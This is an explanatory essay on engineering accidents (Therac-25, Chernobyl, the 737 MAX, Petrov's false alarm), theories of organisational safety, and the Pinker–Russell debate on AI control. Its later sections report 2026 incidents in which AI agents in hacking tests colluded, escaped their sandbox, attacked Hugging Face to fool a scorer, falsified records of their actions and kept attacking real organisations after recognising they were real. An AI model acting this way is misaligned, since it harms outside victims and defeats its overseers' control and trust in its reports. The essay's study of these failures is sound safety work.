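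The Therac-20 is an unusually good comparison because its software also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on one, and a physicist eventually traced this to the odd ways they edited prescriptions. The hardware prevented the error from causing an overdose, so it only blew fuses. AECL fixed both known faults in the Therac-25 and, under pressure from regulators and clinics, added hardware that could stop the beam independently. In the terms used so far, the Therac-25 overdoses were small losses of control, since the machine was capable of treating patients and the operators could not see what it was doing to them.

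### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK. Neutrons split uranium atoms in its fuel, and each split released heat and more neutrons. Water flowing past the fuel carried the heat away and also absorbed some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so when more of the water boiled, the chain reaction sped up and boiled still more. Engineers call this a *positive void coefficient*, where the voids are steam bubbles. Hotter fuel slows the reaction, and at high power this outweighs the effect of the steam. Below about 20% of full power the steam effect is stronger, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, and the reactor becomes prone to sudden surges.

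The size of the effect matters because it can decide whether the reactor stays controllable. A small share of the neutrons (β) appears with a delay, which gives people and machines time to control the reactor. If the reactivity (roughly, the chain reaction's tendency to grow) exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, far too fast for control rods to stop it. The RBMK's designers had calculated that losing water would add about 2β at first, and that the effect would then reverse and shut the reactor down. Later calculations, some made before the accident, gave 5β and a runaway reaction.

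The control rods were also flawed. They slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, and took 18 seconds to lower fully into the core. A length of graphite hung below each rod to keep water out of the channel while the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod replaced this water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before it slowed.

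Whether this was dangerous depended on how many rods were already partly in. Operators tracked this with the *reactivity margin*, the absorbing power still in the core, counted in rods. The minimum was 15. The operators thought of the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that a low margin also made the steam effect stronger. They also could not easily check it, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result.

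On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine spinning down after a power failure could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. Controllers of the regional grid had asked them to wait, so the reactor had spent hours at half power. As the staff lowered it further, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. They pulled out more control rods, raised the power to 200 megawatts, and went ahead although the test plan called for 700. A later calculation put the reactivity margin at the equivalent of eight control rods. The test began at 1:23:04. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising too fast, and within another six seconds the pressure was rising in the space around the reactor.

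Two workers died at the plant within hours, and radiation sickness killed 28 people in the following months, according to the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers. Many of these cancers were attributable to the accident, and most were treatable. That year a group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Estimates for all of Europe are higher and much less certain.

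Soviet engineers had found nearly all the weaknesses beforehand. An RBMK near Leningrad had an accident in 1975, and the following year a government commission recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown. In late 1983, start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and at the reactor that later exploded, showed that the control rods could speed up the reaction as they entered the core. The reactor's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might do the same, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangers. The chief designer told the other plants about the problem and promised restrictions on raising the rods all the way. The restrictions never came, apparently because most people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A Soviet commission that re-examined the accident found that the engineers knew about the defects but had never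 calculated how bad the results could be.

Soviet experts at first blamed mainly the operators. In August 1986 they told a meeting in Vienna that the prime cause was a very unlikely combination of rule violations. They disclosed the steam effect, which the Los Angeles Times described that month in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but left out the effect of the control rods. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this account, then revised it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, no rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although one should have. The advisers still thought that the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot.

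They could not establish what started the surge, but thought the falling flow of water had probably contributed and the rods were probably decisive. An article in Nuclear Engineering International disputes the role of the water. According to the article, the flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds, and the automatic regulator handled this without any rise in power. If that is right, the rods are even more likely to have caused the surge, and the operators set off the explosion by pressing the button that should have prevented it.

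### The Soviet satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite network indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer in the command bunker near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived. The Soviet military never published an inquiry, so most of the story comes from Petrov's interviews and other officers' recollections.

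The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rocket's hot exhaust would stand out against black space. That night the sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up. The network had been on duty for only about a year, and its tests had evidently not covered this alignment.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would not have prevented Soviet retaliation. He knew the system was new and thought the military had rushed it into service. Ground radar showed no missiles, although it could not have detected them until some minutes after launch.

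Disbelieving an alarm is reasonable if attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one night in 100,000 and always sets off the alarm, while a false alarm comes on one night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001), or about 1%. The small number of missiles would lower it further. But this reasoning depends on what people believe about the enemy. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and some Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. An officer who thought war was imminent could have believed the same alarm.

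Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. The country's leaders would have decided whether to retaliate, so he was not the last barrier to nuclear war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the UN said that no single warning system could have triggered a retaliation. Still, he corrected an error that the machine could not have detected itself. The machine's one task was to tell missiles from everything else, so its failure was a capability shortfall.

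### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS acted when a vane on the side of the aircraft showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

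On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably set it wrongly. In response to the false reading, MCAS, an automatic flight control system, pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, but a few seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS acted on another false reading and pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

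Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they cut the power and landed safely, but they did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The Ethiopian crew knew to cut the power because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash, and they did so. But by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

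Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing employees had seen signs of the danger years earlier. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption in certification was that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. Boeing nevertheless left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

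The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests covered the effect of MCAS moving the tail by mistake, but did not include a broken vane. A broken vane also shakes the control column and sets off warnings about speed and altitude, so the real crews had to find the cause while several alarms were going off.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, European regulators followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights in January 2023. MCAS now compares readings from both vanes and switches off if they disagree. It acts only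 once for each event and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Pilots also practise for its failure in a simulator.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the position of those pilots in a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable. But they leave the operator with the parts they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

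Bainbridge thought that people are badly suited to both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Taking over is harder still. Without practice, operators lose their manual skill and their feel for how the process behaves, which they acquire mainly by controlling it. Yet they take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before. Because the most reliable automation gives operators the least practice, it may require the most expensive training.

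At Chernobyl, the automatic controls and the instruments inside the core were much better suited to normal power than to low power. According to the IAEA, an operator at low power might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying largely on experience and intuition, but the crew had little or no experience of a reactor in the state they had put it in. The Tyler operator had to supervise software that displayed wrong information, and she had been taught that an overdose was virtually impossible. Petrov came closer to what Bainbridge wanted, because he was an engineer who understood how the warning system worked.

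Her argument is a reason to doubt that a human supervisor will catch whatever the machine gets wrong, particularly if the designer counted the supervisor as an independent safeguard in the calculations. The machine's failure can confuse the supervisor, in which case the two fail together. Her argument does not mean that people would be safer without automation. Flying became far safer during the decades in which airlines automated it, though better engines, radar and training also helped.

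### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents follow from the way a system is built, however careful its operators are. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called such accidents *normal* because the structure of the system makes them likely sooner or later, though they may be very rare.

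Two properties produce such accidents. Perrow called the first *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to stop or improvise.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
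| Simple interactions | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, space missions |

A university is complex, but if two departments book the same room, one of them can move its class. Operators of a nuclear power station have no such leeway. Perrow thought that managing one also involves contradictory requirements. Tight coupling requires strict central control, so that everybody does exactly the right thing at once, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to think. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and run things like chemical plants and aircraft more carefully.

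The Chernobyl rods fit Perrow's theory well, because they were a safety device that caused harm through an interaction its users did not understand. Other details fit it badly. Engineers had measured the problem with the rods and proposed remedies, so the reactor's structure did not make the 1986 accident unavoidable. The Therac-20's locks and fuses were extra safety devices, and they worked. Perrow later argued that most of the famous disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl, came from ordinary bad management and were not normal accidents in his sense. Critics such as the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins add that he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. Without one, people may call a system complex just because it has had an accident.

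### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead looked for organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems with remarkably few disasters. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear power station, and called these *high-reliability organisations*.

On an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets within metres of fuel and bombs, and many of them are around twenty. The researchers found that leaders put safety ahead of other goals, that several people watched every critical step, and that crews trained constantly and reported their own mistakes. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Crews normally follow strict rank, but when the deck gets busy, authority passes to whoever knows the job, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing.

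This shows that Perrow's two demands can coexist, at least where an organisation can practise every day and has plenty of money and people. Operators at Chernobyl could not safely rehearse a runaway reactor on a real one. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers selected organisations that had done well, and others with the same habits may have had disasters.

### Sagan's test

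The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He meant this to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the weapons had never gone off by accident or started an accidental war, and the military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful. If high-reliability theory held for any organisation, it should have held for this one, and the archives should have contained few serious close calls.

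Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and sounded the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

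In both incidents a safeguard produced the danger. This is Sagan's most useful point, because high-reliability theorists relied heavily on backups. Whether a backup helps depends on how it is connected. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently. If either can trigger a response, false responses occur on about two days in 1,000. If both must agree, false responses occur on one day in a million, but a single failed sensor can then hide a real attack. A shared cause, such as one test tape feeding several screens, removes most of the benefit of requiring agreement.

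Sagan also found that organisations learned less from these incidents than they should have, because people had careers and reputations to protect. AECL's replies to the clinics suggest the same problem. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though neither theory explained it perfectly.

La Porte replied that Sagan had made a straw man of his group's position. The group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, he said, and had never promised that good organisation would prevent every accident. That is a fair point, and it narrows the disagreement considerably, since both sides can accept that good habits lower the rate of accidents without bringing it to zero. They still disagree about whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which depends on how much harm an accident would do. An accident every few decades may be acceptable for an aircraft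 carrier but not for a nuclear arsenal.

Sagan's evidence can also be read more hopefully, since none of his close calls ended in a nuclear explosion. The safeguards may have worked, or people may have been lucky. To decide between these explanations, one would have to know how near each incident came to disaster and how many independent barriers were left, not just how many incidents there were.

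### Cases chosen because they failed

The Therac-25, Chernobyl and the 737 MAX are famous because they killed people, and Petrov's alarm because it might have. Cases chosen this way can show how a failure happens but not how often, since that requires knowing how many machines, flights or alarms had nothing go wrong.

Looking only at disasters can make warnings seem more predictive than they are. Somebody had raised the problem beforehand at AECL, in the Soviet nuclear industry and at Boeing, but these cases don't show how often similar warnings were followed by no disaster. Suppose that engineers write worried memos about 200 out of 1,000 plants, and that two of those 200 later explode while none of the other 800 do. Every disaster had a warning, but 99% of the warned plants were fine. The memos were still worth acting on, because only warned plants exploded, even though a disaster was unlikely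 at any particular one.

A rough crash rate is available only for the 737 MAX. It had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it, or about once every 250,000 flights. Someone who took one flight a day on it could have expected to wait almost 700 years for a crash. That rate was still far higher than the rate for other modern airliners, and regulators were right to ground the plane. It could therefore seem completely dependable to nearly everyone who flew on it while being unacceptably dangerous.

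Nobody can do this calculation properly for the Therac-25. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident, but there is no comparable count for all eleven machines. The number of failures is also uncertain. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the Food and Drug Administration knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Doctors at first attributed several Therac-25 burns to other causes, and the Yakima staff X-rayed a patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.

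## Whether machines can be highly capable while human control of them fails

Boeing tested MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, in simulators, but did not simulate the kind of sensor failure that later led to two crashes. Engineers who could build something far more capable than an airliner would presumably be better at testing too. If so, the people able to build a machine powerful enough to take over would also be the least likely to let it do so. The psychologist Steven Pinker bases an objection to takeover stories on roughly this idea.

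### Pinker's objection

In the 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker discusses stories in which an AI causes a catastrophe by accident. In one, an AI told to control the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because he thinks they require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too dim to understand a simple request.

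He thinks real engineering looks nothing like this. People develop a technology gradually, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it. As evidence, he cites death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents, which have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers who studied accident statistics and changed their rules and designs in response.

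Pinker also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want to dominate people. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it does not supply the goal. Humans have a desire for power alongside their intelligence because they evolved by competing with each other, and nobody has to build that desire into a computer. Even a machine that did want power would need people to make its processors and connect it to the world.

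The accident figures are good evidence that societies can make dangerous technologies much safer. Engineers did this by learning from accident statistics, which was possible because there had been many accidents, most of them small enough for society to survive and obvious enough to count. Some of Pinker's other evidence is now outdated. In 2019 he wrote that AI succeeded only at narrow tasks that required no step-by-step or abstract reasoning, and that no program had made a move toward taking over the lab. His arguments about engineers and goals do not depend on those limits, so they need a separate answer.

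### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out his worries about AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He and Pinker argued about them in June 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. Their forecasts differed less than one might expect. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. But he thought that the usual way of building AI had a flaw, and that people would fix it only if somebody kept pointing it out.

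Designers usually give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Pinker objected that even a car isn't designed around a single goal, since it also has brakes and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that a thousand goals work the same way as one, because together they rank the possible futures from best to worst. That ranking will leave out things that people care about but never thought to list. Nobody would list the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. The machine is free to change anything that isn't listed, and it will usually push it to an extreme if that helps even slightly with the listed goals.

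Greater capability can make a mistaken objective more harmful. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between fields and a river. People care about both, and each additional unit matters less than the one before, so they value the result at √(water for the fields) + √(water for the river). An even split is best and is worth about 14.1. Now suppose the designers forget the river and tell the system to get as much water to the fields as possible. A less capable system that diverts only 70 units to the fields produces a value of about 13.8, which is close to the best. A more capable system diverts all 100 and produces a value of 10, the lowest of any split.

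Pinker would say somebody would notice the dry river during testing. Russell thought this was optimistic. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still sold it with a fault in its arithmetic. Each of those calculations had a correct answer to check against. To test a powerful AI in the same way, engineers would have to simulate everything it might do in the world and decide in each case whether people would be happy with the result.

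Russell also described an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who then led the company's AI research. According to Russell, LeCun said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and use it all over the world. Russell offered click-through, or how often people click on what a website shows them, as an example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago because it was the incorrect objective. This report has only Russell's account of the conversation, which supports both sides of the argument, since capable engineers gave a wrong objective to a system used by billions of people but also found the mistake and replaced the objective.

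Pinker argued against Russell by quoting Russell's own remark that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down" because that is simply what building bridges means. In the same way, Pinker said, AI that avoids idiotic side effects is just AI. The comparison works for harms that also ruin the product, as when a bridge collapses. But an AI system can do everything its buyer wanted and still harm someone else, or harm the buyer in ways that take years to appear. A company that makes its system more capable can show customers the improvement right away, while customers mostly see no difference when the system becomes safer.

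Pinker came close to making this argument himself. Russell had borrowed the idea that the fossil fuel industry behaves like a machine with a badly chosen objective. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. That is probably right, and it explains why a society full of skilled engineers who care about safety can still fail to address a known harm for a century.

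His best reply concerned the powers machines have in these stories. If the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything an AI might do, it is also too complicated for the AI to foresee everything people might do, and the AI will make mistakes. This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but a weaker one against a loss of control. The machine only has to find one opening that its supervisors missed, and it can try many times if its failed attempts go unnoticed.

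The idea of a brilliant machine that misunderstands a simple request is less contradictory than Pinker suggests, because he himself separates intelligence from goals. A machine might understand exactly what people meant and still do something else because its training rewarded something else. In 2020 this was a philosophical possibility, but by the summer of 2026 people could check the written reasoning of some machines.

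### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran thousands of AI agents in separate environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

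OpenAI invited two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate the behaviour of a group of AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator powers over several groups of machines.

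The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had reached each answer. Much of what followed was an attempt to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned the check on, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers, and the attack gained them nothing.

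OpenAI writes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their tasks. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, give a slightly different explanation. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing answers mattered less. This fits the evidence better, since many of the agents already had a way to produce answers. It is also more worrying, because an agent that can manipulate scoring can make every later result worthless, not just the results of one test. The investigators found falsified records of the agents' own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the falsifications they saw were small and easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

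These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential material from the report. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted. But the evidence for the attack's scale does not depend on interpreting that reasoning correctly, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion independently.

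Pinker was right that a complex system need not put its own survival first, which he illustrated in the podcast with the bee that dies when it stings. Some of the agents likewise deliberately ended their own runs, and so probably failed their own tasks, to get information for the others. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or even wanted to survive. This did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents still acquired administrator powers, which were useful for passing a test.

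The evidence goes against him on misunderstanding, because the agents understood well enough what people wanted from them and joined the attack anyway. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents already in contact with the others when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly took part.

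OpenAI's account of the training suggests why. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the program it was using had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying system without permission and changed the time there. The post then showed what the instructions required, so the training rewarded the agent. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. This is a small example of the omission Russell describes, because the objective covered whether the agent finished the task but not how.

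A trait that makes a model more capable can also make it more dangerous. OpenAI wanted its agents to be persistent because hard problems require persistence. A model that gave up more easily would have been less useful but safer, because the agents kept working on tasks they could not solve, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something forbidden.

### Three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into

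On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its incident, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

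Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target but came across real ones. Three models encountered real targets, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real.

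- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on the public internet, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on, its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
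- An internal research model searched through about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had false information about where they were. That seems fair for much of what happened, but it does not cover the four runs in which Opus 4.7 no longer believed the false information and carried on. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and it says it wants an outside review by METR. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to establish a trend.

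### What went wrong in the tests

Each company made mistakes in setting up its tests, each had models that behaved badly, and each was slow to notice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Some tasks may have been impossible, and the barrier around the agents had unknown weaknesses | The test machines had internet access that nobody had intended |
| Model behaviour | Agents broke out and attacked another company, although their reasoning recognised this as out of bounds | One model continued after recognising a real target, one reasoned its way back to a false belief, and one stopped |
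| Monitoring | Staff saw several warning signs and let the tests continue or resume | Nobody noticed the earliest incidents for about three months |

The set-up mattered a great deal at OpenAI. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as any other (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). But people often give each other impossible jobs without meaning to. A plumber who cannot reach a pipe tells the customer rather than breaking into the house next door to reach it. A system that is safe only when its tasks are all possible will not be safe for long in ordinary use.

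OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another, and an internal team noticed some of the messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through a weakness nobody had known about.

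Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced three days later that somebody had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. It was finally alerted by agents breaking into its own research computers, where they gained administrator powers. Pinker's observation that no program had made a move toward taking over the lab was no longer quite true, although these agents broke into the lab's machines only for the sake of a test.

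OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. That is reasonable, because better agent behaviour, better security, or a more serious response to the June alarm could each have prevented the attack.

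Several of the protections that failed together rested on the same belief, that nothing inside a test can do real damage. That belief made it seem safe to switch off safeguards and made an alarm from a test seem less urgent. Anthropic gives a similar account of its own case, in which fictional scenarios had made the tests look low-risk. The false belief undermined all these protections at once, making this a common-cause failure of the kind that worried critics of the missile shield.

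The engineers at both companies were testing their machines before giving them responsibility, as Pinker said engineers would, so they were not the idiots of his dilemma. He pictured testing as a safe step before the danger begins, as it is for most products. A car in a crash test, for example, cannot leave the building and hit somebody. But to find out how dangerous a capable AI is, a company has to run it with its dangerous abilities intact, so the test itself needs safeguards. Those safeguards have to be good enough for a machine whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

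A defender of Pinker can still point out that both companies were testing with fewer protections than their customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were less than 1% as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial product. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the incident, but the difference is large. The companies also published what had happened and stopped the tests involved. Technologies become safer through small failures in this way, provided that people notice them, but neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

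None of these incidents was a takeover or close to one. The agents controlled some computers for some days before people regained control, and nobody reported any physical injuries. The incidents do show that a machine can be capable enough to break into well-defended companies while its makers fail to control it, or even to notice what it is doing. They don't show how often this happens, because both companies looked for it in hacking tests, where it was most likely, and they are little guide to how much worse it could get. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Russell had counted on early warnings when he said he did not expect a catastrophe. The attack was an early warning, but the people best placed to recognize it took weeks to do so.

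### Systematic and random errors

The next such incident may be a larger version of the last one, with more agents pursuing a bad goal more skilfully, or capable machines may mostly fail by being erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which is more likely.

They gave a model the same task many times and looked at how its errors varied. Suppose the right answer is 10. One machine answers 14 every time. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both are always wrong by 4, so their average squared error is the same, 16. But the first machine is consistently wrong in one direction, while the second is right on average and wildly unsteady. Statisticians call the consistent part *bias* and the unsteady part *variance*, and they divide the average squared error into the two:

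error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues defined a model's *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the machine that always answers 14 and 1 for the machine that alternates. A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would have low incoherence, while one that acted erratically, which they called being a "hot mess", would have high incoherence.

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They adapted the calculation for tasks without a numerical answer. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

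The clearest result was that models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning or acting. The effect of size was less consistent. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent, or even less so. Among the small trained models, greater size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that models improved faster at identifying the right goal than at pursuing it consistently. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

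This is a welcome attempt to replace intuition with measurement, but incoherence is easy to misread because it is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. If an improved model's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though it is both more accurate and steadier, with total error down from 20 to 2. A rise in incoherence can therefore mean that a model has become more erratic, or only that its consistent mistakes have fallen faster than its random ones. Most of the tasks were also much shorter than the several days the agents spent on Hugging Face, and the models tested are no longer among the strongest.

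In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents also shared what they found, which repeated runs of one model cannot capture. Suppose that each agent, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stumbling on a way into another company. Anyone who tested a single agent would call this a rare accident. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds a way is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and if that agent tells the others, hundreds can follow. Random errors by individual agents thus become quite predictable in the group. The agents' response to the discovery was not very random either, since nearly all of those active at the time joined in.

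The kind of error that capable AI mostly makes affects which past accidents are useful guides. If its errors are mostly random, independent checks will help a lot, just as false alarms become much rarer when two separate sensors have to agree. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, although this isn't possible for actions that cannot be undone. The closest comparisons for random errors would be accidents in which an unlucky combination of small faults got past the safeguards, like the false alarms Scott Sagan found in the nuclear archives.

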